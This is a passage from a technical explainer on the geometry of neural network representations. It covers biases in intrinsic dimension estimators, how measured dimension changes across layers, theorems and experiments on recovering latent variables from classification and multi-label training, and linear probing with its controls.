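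The dimension can also depend on the scale at which it is measured. In *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019) give the example of a sheet of paper, which is two-dimensional to someone drawing on it but three-dimensional at the scale of its molecules. The scale at which TwoNN measures depends on how densely the points are packed. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a plane and added tiny noise in 20 directions. With subsamples of about 1,000 points, the estimate was 2. With more points, neighbours were closer together, so the noise raised the estimate. They recommend repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller subsamples and looking for a range where it stays constant. In *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) extend the method to more distant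 neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to noise and lets researchers measure how the dimension changes with scale.

Small samples also distort the participation ratio, by making it too low. With n inputs it can't exceed n − 1. For a cloud with equal variance in D directions, the measured ratio is roughly nD/(n + D), so 100 inputs from a 100-dimensional cloud give about 50, and 1,000 inputs give about 91. Noise raises the ratio because it adds variance in every direction. For a ring in a layer of 100 units, with a variance of 1 in each of its two directions, adding noise with a variance of 0.01 to every unit raises the ratio from 2 to 4.4.

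*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes both biases in measurements on transformers. The noise variance differed up to 700-fold between training runs, so an uncorrected comparison could mostly reflect noise. To correct for this, the paper splits repeated measurements of the same items into two halves and computes the ratio from the covariance between the halves, where independent noise averages out. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a corrected estimator that recovers the true value on synthetic data and barely changes with sample size on recordings from brains and a language model.

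TwoNN can overestimate or underestimate the dimension, depending on the data. Ansuini and colleagues treat estimates above about 20 as lower bounds. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, also found underestimates on synthetic data. But Facco and colleagues report overestimates for Gaussian clouds and for cubes with sharp edges. A sensible check is to run the estimator on artificial data with a known dimension and the same number of points.

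Curvature affects linear measures most. A short arc has a participation ratio close to 1, and a full ring has a ratio of 2. A curve that keeps turning in new directions can have a ratio close to the width of the layer, even though one variable generates it. Andriopoulos and colleagues found a milder case in a network trained to control a simulated running robot. TwoNN estimated the intrinsic dimension of the network's final activity at 3.6. When they fitted one flat four-dimensional subspace to all the points, the error was 0.084. When they fitted a separate subspace to each point and its 64 nearest neighbours, the error fell to 0.00035, so the surface was nearly flat locally but curved overall.

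TwoNN handles curvature better, as long as neighbours are close enough for the surface between them to be nearly flat. Tight folds remain a problem because two points can be close in hidden space but far apart along the surface. For example, TwoNN can give a sparsely sampled spiral the same dimension as a filled disc.

In a ReLU layer, a dead unit, which outputs zero for every input, adds to the width but not to the spread. Dividing each unit's activity by its standard deviation fails for a dead unit, whose standard deviation is zero, and gives a unit that responds to only a handful of inputs as much weight as any other. Units that are off in only part of the input space make the dimension vary from place to place. In the two-unit ReLU layer for the number line, for example, the intrinsic dimension is 0 below −1/2, where all inputs map to a single point, and 1 above it, where they map to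 a bent line. Deleting duplicate points would let TwoNN run, but it would also hide the collapsed region.

Finally, the measured dimension depends on whether the categories are pooled or measured separately. For the four collapsed categories, the participation ratio is about 3 when the points are pooled, but within a single category it depends only on the residual noise. TwoNN gives similar estimates both ways if each category has many points. With only two points per category, a point's nearest neighbour may be in its own category and its second nearest in another. If those neighbours are 0.1 and 1 away, the distance ratio μ is 10, and a set of such points gives an estimate of 0.43. The estimate is this low because the categories are tightly clustered, and it does not correspond to the dimension of any real surface.

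### The rise and fall across layers

Two groups measured intrinsic dimension layer by layer in 2019 and found similar patterns. Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 networks trained on ImageNet, using 500 images from each of seven categories and measuring each category separately. The estimate rose, then fell towards the output. In the VGG and ResNet families, it peaked at 100 to 120, between a fifth and two fifths of the way through the network.

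Recanatesi and colleagues trained two smaller networks, one on pictures of clothing and one on CIFAR-10, and also measured the dimension of each category separately. They used one method based on nearest neighbours and another based on longer distances along the surface. Both estimates rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, with values of around ten in layers with thousands of units. Doubling the width of the intermediate layers hardly changed the dimension.

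The surfaces were also curved. In the last hidden layer of a VGG network, Ansuini and colleagues needed about 200 principal components to cover 90% of the variance, but TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 18. The TwoNN estimate for a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance was about a hundred times higher, so the covariance alone did not explain the low value. In an untrained copy of the network, the TwoNN estimate barely changed across layers. The number of principal components changed across layers in a similar way before and after training.

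Ansuini and colleagues then compared the estimated dimension of each network's last hidden layer with its test error. Using about 2,000 training images pooled from all categories, they estimated dimensions between 12 and 25. Networks with lower estimates made fewer errors on new images, with a correlation of 0.94. To see what happens when generalisation is impossible, they trained a small network on MNIST digits with shuffled labels. It still fitted every training label, but the estimated dimension grew through the later layers instead of falling.

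This result can be consistent with neural collapse, which the unconstrained-features model predicts even for random labels. TwoNN's estimate depends on the shape of the clusters but not their size, so tight clusters with irregular residual noise can still have a high estimated dimension.

Recanatesi and colleagues proposed a reason for the fall in later layers. Gradient descent estimates the loss from small batches of examples, which makes the weight updates noisy. As a simplification, they added random noise to the readout weights. For one output with target 1, readout weights (1, 0) and a noise variance of 0.01 per weight, the average squared error is

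(1 − h₁)² + 0.01(h₁² + h₂²).

The activity (1, 5) gives the right answer on average but has an error of 0.26, while (1, 0) has an error of 0.01. With noise, activity in directions that the readout ignores therefore increases the error. In a seven-layer network, injecting noise into the weights during training strengthened the reduction in dimension. With ReLU units the reduction can be incomplete, because some of the ignored activity may be needed to keep activities from being negative.

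### How the early claims have held up

The rise in early layers cannot be a rise in true intrinsic dimension, which can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next. A trained network computes each layer from the one before it, so if d coordinates determine the input, the same d coordinates determine the activity in every later layer. Ordinary layers are also continuous and have bounded slopes, so they can't turn a curve into a filled area.

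An experiment by Ansuini and colleagues helps explain the measured rise. They changed the overall brightness of each MNIST image by a large random amount, which stretched the data along one direction. The estimated dimension of the inputs fell from about 13 to about 3, although an extra source of variation cannot reduce the number of coordinates needed. The estimate fell because differences in brightness now dominated the distances between images and masked the other variables. In a network trained on these images, the estimated dimension rose and then fell across the layers, which it had not done with the original digits. Ansuini and colleagues concluded that early layers remove strong but irrelevant variation. Removing it raises the estimated dimension because the estimator can then detect the other variables.

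*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte, 2026) argues from theory and experiments that common estimators do not track the true intrinsic dimension of hidden activity. It also looks for other factors that could explain the published patterns. If the argument is right, the measurements may still be useful for comparing layers, but a value of 18 does not mean that 18 variables describe the activity.

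The shape of the curve also varies with the data. In *Pre-processing and Compression*, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) trained six kinds of convolutional network on two-category tasks from eleven image collections. The dimension peaked on average 57% of the way through the network for natural images and 35% for medical images. The two groups overlapped, however, and for prostate scans the estimate hardly rose and peaked almost immediately. Across the collections, the peak was about twice the estimated dimension of the input images, with a correlation of 0.89. A layer can't double the true dimension, so this factor also points to a limit of the estimator. Hadfield found that a different measure of dimension decreased through the layers of two language models.

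The link with accuracy is harder to interpret. Ansuini and colleagues pooled 2,000 images, about two for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. With so few images per category, tighter clustering within categories can lower the TwoNN estimate even if the number of variables stays the same. The correlation of 0.94 may therefore partly reflect how well the more accurate networks had clustered their categories.

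Using the participation ratio, Yadav found the opposite relationship across 52 ImageNet networks. Those with a higher ratio in the final layer tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.50, or 0.67 after controlling for the number of weights. In eight text models trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, a higher ratio went with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.96. The best model had a ratio of 1.3 and the worst had 4.4.

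The number of categories, K, may explain the change of sign. Complete collapse gives a ratio of K − 1, which is 999 for ImageNet and 1 for the film reviews, so a network that separates its categories better might approach K − 1 from below on ImageNet and from above on the film reviews. But even within a single architecture, the ratio does not reliably rank networks by accuracy. One ResNet-18 that Yadav trained on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 94.4% and a ratio of 4.1, while another had an accuracy of 86.8% and a ratio of 9.8.

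Yadav also added noise to the final activity to try to show that dimension affects accuracy. In the second ResNet-18, this raised the ratio by 219 but lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Noise can also cause errors directly, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. Removing directions was more informative. Keeping only the top nine of the 512 principal components lowered accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, while keeping eight lowered it by 3 points. With ten categories, K − 1 is nine, so in this network the directions with the most variance were almost exactly those needed for the readout.

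Lowering the dimension of the activity can hurt performance on some tasks. Andriopoulos and colleagues compared the intrinsic dimension of the final activity with that of the targets in networks trained to predict continuous quantities. In one robot-control task with two target quantities, the activity of some networks lay on a curve, although the targets had an intrinsic dimension of 2. A smooth readout cannot map a curve onto a whole two-dimensional surface, so these networks could not produce every target. With few examples or noisy targets, test error was lowest when the two dimensions were about equal. With plenty of clean data, test error kept falling as the dimension of the activity rose above that of the targets. Classification tolerates far stronger compression because K separate points are enough to represent K labels.

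## When the layer recovers the variables behind the data

A layer whose intrinsic dimension matches the number of latent variables, d, may not have kept those variables. Suppose the disc images vary in horizontal position, height and brightness. A layer that keeps height and brightness but discards horizontal position has intrinsic dimension 2, and so does a layer that keeps horizontal position and height but discards brightness.

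A layer can also keep the right variables in a form that a linear map cannot read. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent latent variables with mean 0 and variance 1 (from here on, z stands for latent variables, not logits). Suppose they are Gaussian and the two hidden activities are

h₁ = z₁, h₂ = z₂ + z₁².

The hidden activity still determines both variables, since z₁ = h₁ and z₂ = h₂ − h₁², and its intrinsic dimension is 2. But the best linear estimate of z₂ from h₁ and h₂ explains only a third of its variance. Someone who used only inputs with z₁ near 1 might wrongly conclude that z₂ is a linear function of h₁ and h₂, because h₂ − 2h₁ + 1 is close to z₂ there. At z₁ = −1, the same formula gives z₂ + 4.

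A layer recovers the latent variables if a single linear map plus a constant computes them from the hidden activity, including on inputs not used to fit the map. The usual score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variable's variance. It is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 when the estimates are only as accurate as always guessing the variable's mean. Individual units need not match individual variables. For example, a layer with h₁ = z₁ + z₂ and h₂ = z₁ − z₂ recovers both variables, since half the sum of the activities is z₁ and half their difference is z₂.

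### From three probabilities to a position

Category labels don't state where an input lies, but accurate probabilities can reveal it. Take three equally common categories, each a Gaussian cloud with variance 1 in every direction, centred at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The log density of a cloud centred at m is −‖z − m‖²/2 plus a constant that is the same for all three. Subtracting the first log density from the other two cancels the squares of z₁ and z₂ and leaves

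log(p₂/p₁) = 2z₁ − 2, log(p₃/p₁) = 2z₂ − 2.

At the point (1.5, 0.5), these log ratios are 1 and −1, and the posterior probabilities are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The log ratios also determine the point, since z₁ = (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 and z₂ = (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5.

If a network outputs the exact posterior, its logit differences equal these log ratios. They are also linear in the hidden activity h, so

z₁ = 1 + ½[(v₂ − v₁)·h + c₂ − c₁],

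where v₁ and v₂ are readout vectors and c₁ and c₂ are biases. A matching formula gives z₂. The formulas hold even if the network receives a 784-pixel image of each point instead of z₁ and z₂. To output the right probabilities for such images, the layers before the readout must undo whatever nonlinear process produced the pixels.

With two hidden units, the activity itself must be a linear function of z₁ and z₂, plus a constant. But with 100 units, the formulas use only two directions and don't constrain activity along the other 98.

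Small changes to the categories break the calculation:

- **Centres on a line.** If the centres are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0), the log ratios are 2z₁ − 2 and 4z₁ − 8. The second is twice the first minus 4, so it adds no information. The points (1.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −3) have the same posterior.
- **A variable unrelated to the label.** If a third variable z₃ is independent of the others and has the same distribution in every category, it adds the same term to every log density and cancels. The layer can keep it or drop it at no cost, like the height of the disc in the left-or-right task.
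- **Too few categories.** K categories give only K − 1 independent log ratios, so recovering d variables requires at least d + 1 categories. With only the first two clouds, nothing in the posterior depends on z₂.
- **Clouds of different widths.** If the second cloud has variance 4, the squares no longer cancel, and log(p₂/p₁) becomes (3/8)(z₁² + z₂²) + z₁/2 − 1/2 − log 4. The points (1, 0.5) and (−7/3, 0.5) then have the same posterior, so even a nonlinear map could not tell them apart from the probabilities.

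Unequal category frequencies are less of a problem. If the first category is twice as common as each of the others, both log ratios fall by log 2, and the readout biases can compensate for the change.

### A theorem for one label per input

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove a similar result for latent variables on a sphere. The theorem has six premises:

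- The latent variables of each input form a point z on the unit sphere in d-dimensional space.
- Each category has its own unit vector u, and its inputs cluster around that vector with a density proportional to e^(κu·z). This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a Gaussian cloud on a sphere. The concentration κ is the same for every category, and a larger κ means tighter clouds.
- The differences between category vectors span all d dimensions, which takes at least d + 1 categories.
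- All categories are equally common.
- A continuous function turns each latent point into an input, and no two latent points produce the same input.
- The layers before the readout can compute any continuous function with d outputs. Together with a readout without biases, they reach the global minimum of cross-entropy over the whole distribution of inputs.

Under these premises, the hidden activity is a linear function of z. The proof uses the same step as the Gaussian example. At the minimum, the output equals the posterior, so for any two categories i and j

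(v_i − v_j)·h = κ(u_i − u_j)·z.

Because the differences u_i − u_j span the latent space, these equations determine z as a linear function of h. If the layer has exactly d hidden units, h is also a linear function of z. In a wider layer, the equations still determine z, but h may also contain other information.

Under the theorem, the layer recovers coordinates in the space containing the sphere. When d = 2, the sphere is a circle with intrinsic dimension 1, and the layer recovers the cosine and sine of the angle. No linear map can turn these into the angle itself, which jumps from 360° back to 0°.

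### Where recovery weakens on artificial data

Reizinger and colleagues tested the theorem on data built to match it, which they generated with a random invertible network. They trained a second network to classify the inputs, then fitted a linear map from its hidden activity to the true latent variables. The table shows average R² on held-out data over five random seeds. The standard case has d = 5, 100 categories and κ = 10, and each other row changes one property.

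| Setting | R² |
|---|---|
| Standard case | 99.8% |
| d = 10 | 97.2% |
| d = 20 | 82.1% |
| 10 categories | 97.5% |
| κ = 50 | 65.5% |
| Gaussian clouds instead of von Mises–Fisher | 99.6% |
| Laplace clouds (sharper peaks, heavier tails) | 85.4% |

R² needs a baseline here because an input's category alone roughly predicts its position. If a layer mapped all inputs in a category to one point and arranged these points like the category vectors, its R² would be about 66% in the standard case. The observed R² is 99.8%, so the layer also represents positions within categories accurately. At κ = 50 the same baseline is about 92%, far above the observed 65.5%, so the network must have misplaced whole categories as well as lost detail within them.

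The data with κ = 50 satisfy the theorem's premises, so the shortfall comes from training. If two categories have vectors 60° apart and an input lies at the centre of one, the logit for that category should exceed the other by κ/2. The gap is 5 when κ = 10, which gives the second category odds of about 1 in 150, and 25 when κ = 50, which gives it odds of about 1 in 70 billion. At such extreme odds, a network can have almost no loss without getting the logits right, so gradient descent does little to correct them.

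Reizinger and colleagues similarly attribute the drop at d = 20 to a few coarse features being enough to bring the loss close to its minimum. Larger batches improved recovery from tightly concentrated clouds, which fits this explanation because averaging over more examples makes a weak gradient easier to follow. They also tried ten categories in 10 and 20 dimensions, which is fewer categories than the theorem requires, and R² was extremely poor.

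The Laplace result has a different cause. In one dimension, two Laplace clouds centred at −1 and 1 with scale 1 have a log ratio of |z + 1| − |z − 1|. This equals 2z between the centres but stays at 2 for every z above 1, so the posterior is the same however far beyond that centre an input lies. Recovery improved as Reizinger and colleagues cut off more of the Laplace distribution's tails.

Replacing up to 80% of the category labels at random reduced R² surprisingly little. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that symmetrical noise should leave the best logits unchanged, but this is not exactly right. With 100 categories and 80% of the labels replaced, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 become 0.188 and 0.0082, and their log ratio shrinks from 6.8 to 3.1. The best logits are then a curved function of position, so the theorem no longer applies. The result is an encouraging sign of robustness, but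 it still needs an explanation.

### How far images meet the premises

Reizinger and colleagues also trained a fully connected network and a ResNet18, both with 512 final activities, to predict the object category in images. The images came from several collections in the DisLib benchmark, all with known variables. After training, the researchers fitted linear maps to variables such as position and size. They report the correlation between true and predicted values, which gives higher numbers than R². A correlation of 0.71 corresponds to an R² of about 0.5.

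| Collection and variable | From pixels | Fully connected network | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| dSprites, size | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Shapes 3D, object size | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| MPI 3D photographs, vertical position | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| smallNORB, camera elevation | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The networks often made the variables much easier to read, but the theorem doesn't explain why. In dSprites, a set of simple white shapes, every shape appears at every size and position. Size and position are therefore unrelated to the label, like z₃ in the Gaussian example, so the posterior doesn't depend on them. The three shapes also provide at most two log ratios. The wide layers may have kept the extra information because training didn't require them to discard it. An untrained network with the same architecture would help test this,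 but the DisLib comparison used only raw pixels as a baseline.

The test on photographs did include untrained networks. In ImageNet-X, human annotators labelled ImageNet images for factors such as whether the picture is unusually dark or the object has an unusual pose. Reizinger and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to predict each factor from the final activities of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time, and repeated the analysis over ten random samples. With the trained networks, the classifiers predicted most factors significantly better than chance, but "darker" and "brighter" were also predictable from untrained networks or raw pixels. Above-chance accuracy on a yes/no factor is also much weaker evidence than recovering a value.

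Real categories depart from the premises because some are more common or more varied than others, and many hardly overlap. Reizinger and colleagues also note that an object's orientation in three dimensions does not correspond to a point on their sphere. When an object is hidden or symmetrical, two latent states can produce the same image. For example, a square looks identical after a quarter turn, so no network can tell from the image which of the two orientations it has.

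### Several yes/no labels turn probabilities into distances

The limit of K − 1 log ratios applies when each input has exactly one of K labels. If each input has several yes/no labels, every label can add a direction. For example, a disc could have one label for whether it is in the right half of the image and another for the upper half. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) prove under what conditions such labels determine the latent variables.

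In their set-up, an input consists of t noisy observations of the same position z. Each observation adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, then passes through a fixed function that never gives two positions the same value. Each label depends on which side of a flat boundary the true position lies. The label is "yes" if a·z > b, where a is a unit vector at right angles to the boundary and b is its offset. The theorem requires three things:

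- The network outputs the correct probability of "yes" for every label, given the noisy observations.
- The vectors a span the latent space, which takes at least d labels.
- The noise is not zero.

The best estimate of the position, μ, is then the average of the noisy observations before the fixed function is applied. By the theorem, the network must encode μ, and a linear map can approximately read it out.

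The reason is that the probability of "yes" depends on how far μ lies from the boundary. Averaging t observations reduces the noise to σ/√t. If μ lies a distance s from the boundary on the "yes" side, the probability is Φ(s√t/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x.

Suppose that four observations of a disc have noise of 0.2, so σ/√t = 0.1, and measure positions from the centre of an image 1 unit wide. The first label is "yes" when z₁ > 0, and the second when 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ > 0. If the network gives them probabilities of 0.841 and 0.023, the position follows in three steps:

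1. The probabilities correspond to 1 and −2 standard deviations, since Φ(1) = 0.841 and Φ(−2) = 0.023.
2. Multiplying by 0.1 gives signed distances of 0.1 and −0.2 from the two boundaries.
3. The first distance gives μ₁ = 0.1. The second gives 0.06 + 0.8μ₂ = −0.2, so μ₂ = −0.325.

One label would restrict the disc to a line parallel to that label's boundary. Two parallel boundaries, such as z₁ = 0 and z₁ = 0.2, would not help, because both give only z₁. Extra boundaries at other angles give more equations than unknowns, and a least-squares fit combines them. Vafidis and colleagues show that if the output errors are independent and average zero, the error in the position falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of labels. However, the outputs share a hidden layer, so their errors may well be correlated.

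The theorem's readout is approximate because most networks produce probabilities with the logistic function, not Φ. A logit of 1 gives a probability of 0.731, which under Φ corresponds to a distance of 0.62 standard deviations. A logit of 5 gives 0.993, which corresponds to 2.47 standard deviations, or 0.49 per unit of logit. Distance is thus nearly proportional to the logit over a wide range, and the logits are linear in the hidden activity.

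Without noise, the correct probability is always 0 or 1, so discs 0.05 and 0.4 units inside the right half both have a probability of 1. With noise (σ/√t = 0.1), their probabilities are 0.69 and 0.99997, so the output contains information about their distances from the boundary.

### Tests on recurrent and feedforward networks

Vafidis and colleagues tested the theorem mainly on recurrent networks with 64 hidden units. Each network received 20 noisy observations of a two-dimensional position, scrambled by a fixed random network, and learned to predict up to 24 yes/no labels. The researchers then froze each network and fitted a linear map from its final hidden activity to the true position.

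Fitting the linear map on data from all four quadrants of the latent space gave a median r² of 0.97. Fitting it on three quadrants and testing it on the fourth gave 0.96. A perfect estimator would score 0.976, because averaging 20 observations leaves some noise. The second test shows that the same linear relation holds in a quadrant left out of the fit. The network had trained on all four quadrants, so the test does not show that it can handle an unfamiliar one.

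Other experiments by Vafidis and colleagues support the theorem's conditions. Recovery was poor with fewer labels than latent variables and improved once there were at least as many. From that point on, small transformers recovered the variables almost perfectly, while recurrent networks often needed more labels. Stronger noise during training also improved recovery when there were few labels. Three labels could then work as well as twelve, although training accuracy fell to a little over 90 per cent. We would expect this if moderate probabilities carry the information about distance.

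Earlier work found that feedforward networks can recover the latent variables without input noise. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) generated inputs by passing five Gaussian latent variables through a network that mixed them nonlinearly, producing activity with a participation ratio of about 190. A second network then learned one or several random yes/no labels, each with a flat boundary in the latent space.

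With one label, the hidden activity collapsed onto a single dimension. With two, it was mostly a flat sheet that combined two of the five variables. Johnston and Fusi then fitted linear maps on half of the latent space and tested them on the other half, where r² exceeded 0.8 with nine labels. In a similar test with new yes/no categories, accuracy exceeded 90% with eight labels.

Their explanation is based on the labels rather than on exact probabilities. With P flat boundaries, the labels vary in P output directions, but they all depend on the same d latent variables. The activity needed to produce them therefore has roughly min(P, d) dimensions, and gradient descent strengthens those dimensions. Once P exceeds d, the network produces all the labels from one shared representation of the latent variables.

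This argument depends on the labels following the latent variables. Johnston and Fusi also divided the latent space into a grid and randomly labeled each cell "yes" or "no". Networks that learned only these grid labels did not recover the variables, because one label was little help in predicting another. But a network that also learned 15 labels with flat boundaries recovered much of the latent structure, even with more than 45 grid labels.

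Recovery without noise is consistent with the theorem of Vafidis and colleagues, because the theorem gives only sufficient conditions. Many coarse answers can also approximate a position. Suppose a variable is spread evenly over a range, and five boundaries divide the range into six equal parts. The number of "yes" answers identifies the part, and predicting its midpoint gives an R² of 1 − 1/36, or about 0.97. With one boundary, the same method gives 0.75. Both scores are possible even if every output is exactly 0 or 1.

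The r² of just above 0.8 in Johnston and Fusi's experiment doesn't establish that the layer kept distances from the origin, although they conclude that it kept information about magnitude. In their simplified analysis, every boundary passes through the origin, so the labels can't distinguish a point from another twice as far away in the same direction. For five independent Gaussian variables, direction alone is enough for an R² of about 0.91.

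An older experiment used continuous targets, which cannot saturate. In *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021) trained image networks to predict ten random nonlinear functions of the latent variables. The shared layer of these networks usually scored higher on measures of how well it separated the variables than the layers of untrained or single-target networks. These measures mostly reward having different units for different variables, so they differ from recovery as defined here. Maziarka and colleagues found no consistent evidence that such separation improved performance on the targets.

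### Labels that share one layer at the same time

A network trained on many labels may still fail to recover the latent variables if it can treat the labels separately. Vafidis and colleagues trained a recurrent network on two labels, with an extra input that indicated which one to answer. One label depended on z₁ − z₂ and the other on z₁ + z₂, so together they spanned the latent space. But the network stored the difference in one part of its hidden space and the sum in another, depending on the extra input, so no readout could obtain both variables from its activity.

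Johnston and Fusi tried a different kind of separation, giving each training example only one of the labels. The network still produced all the answers from the same activity, and nothing in the input indicated which label would count. The layer still recovered the variables, but it took 14 labels instead of nine for r² to pass 0.8. The contrast suggests that the hidden activity for each input has to support all the answers, even if the training data never provide them all at once.

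The added labels also have to distinguish inputs that the network would otherwise merge. In the XOR network with two angles, 30° and 150° land on the same hidden point. Another label that depended only on the sines could leave them there, because they have the same sine, but a label that depended on the cosine would force the network to separate them.

### How collapse and recovery can both be true

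Under neural collapse, every input in a category has the same hidden activity, so no map can recover where an input lay within its category. This is consistent with the recovery theorems because the two results describe different training targets. The theorems assume exact posterior probabilities over the whole distribution of inputs, while collapse comes from training for a long time on a finite set that the network can classify perfectly.

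In the three-Gaussian example, a network that outputs the posterior gives different probabilities at (1.5, 0.5) and (2.5, 0.5), so it must represent the difference between the two points. If both are training examples labelled as the second category, a wide network that has memorised the training labels can push the probability of that category towards 1 at both points. Their difference in position then no longer affects the training loss.

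A collapsed layer would still have a positive R² in this example. The category means of z₁ are 0, 2 and 0, which have a variance of 8/9, and each cloud adds a variance of 1. The category alone therefore explains 47% of the variance in z₁. Within a single category, the R² would be zero.

As Gaussian categories move apart and approach collapse, recovery gets harder. If the second centre is at (10, 0) instead of (2, 0), log(p₂/p₁) becomes 10z₁ − 50, which is still linear, so the exact posterior still determines z₁. But the odds of the second category against the first are e^(−50) at (0, 0) and e^(−40) at (1, 0). With only these two categories, the probability of the first rounds to 1 at both points in ordinary computer arithmetic. The theorem of Reizinger and colleagues allows recovery from such tiny differences, but representing them barely lowers the training loss. Their result at κ = 50 is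 a milder case of the same problem.

A layer can recover the latent variables and still have evenly spaced class means. With d + 1 categories, a linear map can turn the class means in the latent space into a simplex, just as it can turn the triangle in the Gaussian example into an equilateral one. With 100 categories and five latent variables, however, the theorem implies that the class means span five dimensions, whereas a simplex would span 99. Even a wide layer therefore cannot form the simplex if its activity is a linear function of only the five variables.

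### What remains unproved for small networks

Both theorems assume a network that already outputs the right probabilities. They do not show that gradient descent will find such a network or how many examples it needs. They also do not guarantee that a loss close to the minimum means nearly perfect recovery. Suppose that, considering only the first two Gaussian categories, the true probability of the second is 0.001 and the network outputs 0.002. The expected loss rises by only 0.0003, but the log ratio is wrong by about 0.69, so the estimate of z₁ is off by 0.35.

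Finite data make the problem harder, because a flexible network can memorise its training labels instead of learning the posterior. Weight decay can prevent this, but it also moves the minimum away from the one assumed in the proofs.

A small hidden layer may also be unable to compute the function needed for recovery. Even if a network receives z₁ and z₂ directly, two tanh units cannot reproduce the three-Gaussian posterior exactly, because the log ratios are linear in z₁ and z₂ and tanh is curved. They can come close with small incoming weights and large readout weights. For example, 10 tanh(0.1z) approximates z, giving 1.97 at z = 2. A penalty on large weights discourages this solution, and if the inputs were a nonlinear transformation of z₁ and z₂, the layer would have to compute a harder function.

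No proof discussed here links the loss a network reaches to the R² of its latent variables when the network has one hidden layer, finite data and ordinary training. Johnston and Fusi found similar results when they changed the width and depth of their networks, which suggests that recovery does not depend on a finely tuned architecture. But their networks learned several labels whose boundaries followed the latent variables, so the finding may not apply to a network trained on a single label.

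## Reading structure out of a hidden layer

A probe is a simple model that predicts a quantity from hidden activity. One kind is a linear map that tests whether the quantity can be recovered. The experimenter has to choose the quantity before fitting the probe. Plots, distances and similarity matrices need less prior knowledge but are easier to misread.

### Principal components and class means

A plot of the first two principal components projects the activity onto the plane that captures the most variance. Projection can't increase the distance between points, so clusters that are separate in the plot are also separate in the layer. But points that overlap in the plot may be far apart in a direction the plot leaves out.

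The axes of the plot need not match any variable. Principal components are always at right angles, but the directions for independent features often aren't, for reasons Bau (2024) discusses in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*. Suppose two independent variables a and b, each either 1 or −1, move the activity along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first principal component is then proportional to a + b and the second to a − b, so neither axis shows a or b alone.

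Distances between class means show which categories are close together but don't account for the spread around each mean. Dividing the distance by the spread corrects for this, much as the variance ratio for neural collapse does. But even the corrected distance can be zero for categories that don't overlap.

### Two shapes that a linear probe misses

If two hidden units are each 1 or −1 and the category depends on the sign of their product, as in XOR, no linear probe can classify all four points. Category A contains (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and category B contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both categories have mean (0, 0), so a linear probe's score, w·h + b, averages b over each category. To classify every point, the scores would have to be positive for A and negative for B, which would require b to be both positive and negative. The best linear probe gets three points right. A logistic probe fitted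 to all four does worse, because its cross-entropy is lowest when every weight is zero and every probability is one half. The product h₁h₂ is 1 for A and −1 for B, so a linear probe that is also given this product can classify all four points.

In the second shape, category A fills a disc of radius 1 and category B lies on a thin ring of radius 2 around the same centre. The means coincide again. Any flat cut that leaves the whole ring on one side also leaves the disc on that side. The best cut runs close to the edge of the disc and separates about a third of the ring from it, which gives an accuracy of about 67% if the categories are equally common. A linear probe can therefore beat chance even when the category depends only on radius. The feature h₁² + h₂² separates the categories completely, since it is at most 1 on the disc and equals 4 on the ring.

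A quadratic probe can solve both tasks because it receives the squares and pairwise products of the activities as extra features. Two units produce three extra features, but 100 units produce 5,050, which makes it easier for the probe to fit accidental patterns. A small neural network can serve as a probe for features that nobody specified in advance, but it also fits accidental patterns more easily.

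When a flexible probe can read a feature from a hidden layer, either the network or the probe may have computed it. For example, if the inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1, a quadratic probe can compute XOR directly from the input. A linear probe can't, but it can read XOR from a hidden layer that contains the units ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), because their sum is 2 when the inputs match and 0 when they differ. Since the probe is linear, the layer must have done the nonlinear step.

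An experimenter can also restrict a probe to k dimensions by mapping the activity linearly to k numbers and predicting from those alone. Raising k until accuracy on new inputs levels off shows how many directions are enough to read the variable. For the cosine and sine of an angle on a ring, two are enough. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, fitted linear probes that predicted a word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activity of the language model ELMo. Probes restricted to ten dimensions were 97.0% accurate, compared with 97.2% without the restriction, although a simplex with one vertex per tag would span 44 dimensions. The number of dimensions that is enough for a probe may differ from both the number of directions the network uses and the intrinsic dimension.

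### Controls and the errors they catch

| Control | What to do | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out inputs | Score the probe on inputs not used to fit it | The probe memorised its examples |
| Shuffled labels | Refit the probe after reassigning labels at random | The score comes from chance, unequal categories or a leak between fitting and test data |
| Untrained network | Probe a copy with its starting weights | Random weights already made the variable readable |
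| Raw input | Fit the same probe to the input | The variable was readable before the first layer |
| Several seeds | Repeat the training and the analysis | The pattern was an accident of one run |
| Limited capacity | Compare simpler and more flexible probes | The probe did the computation itself |

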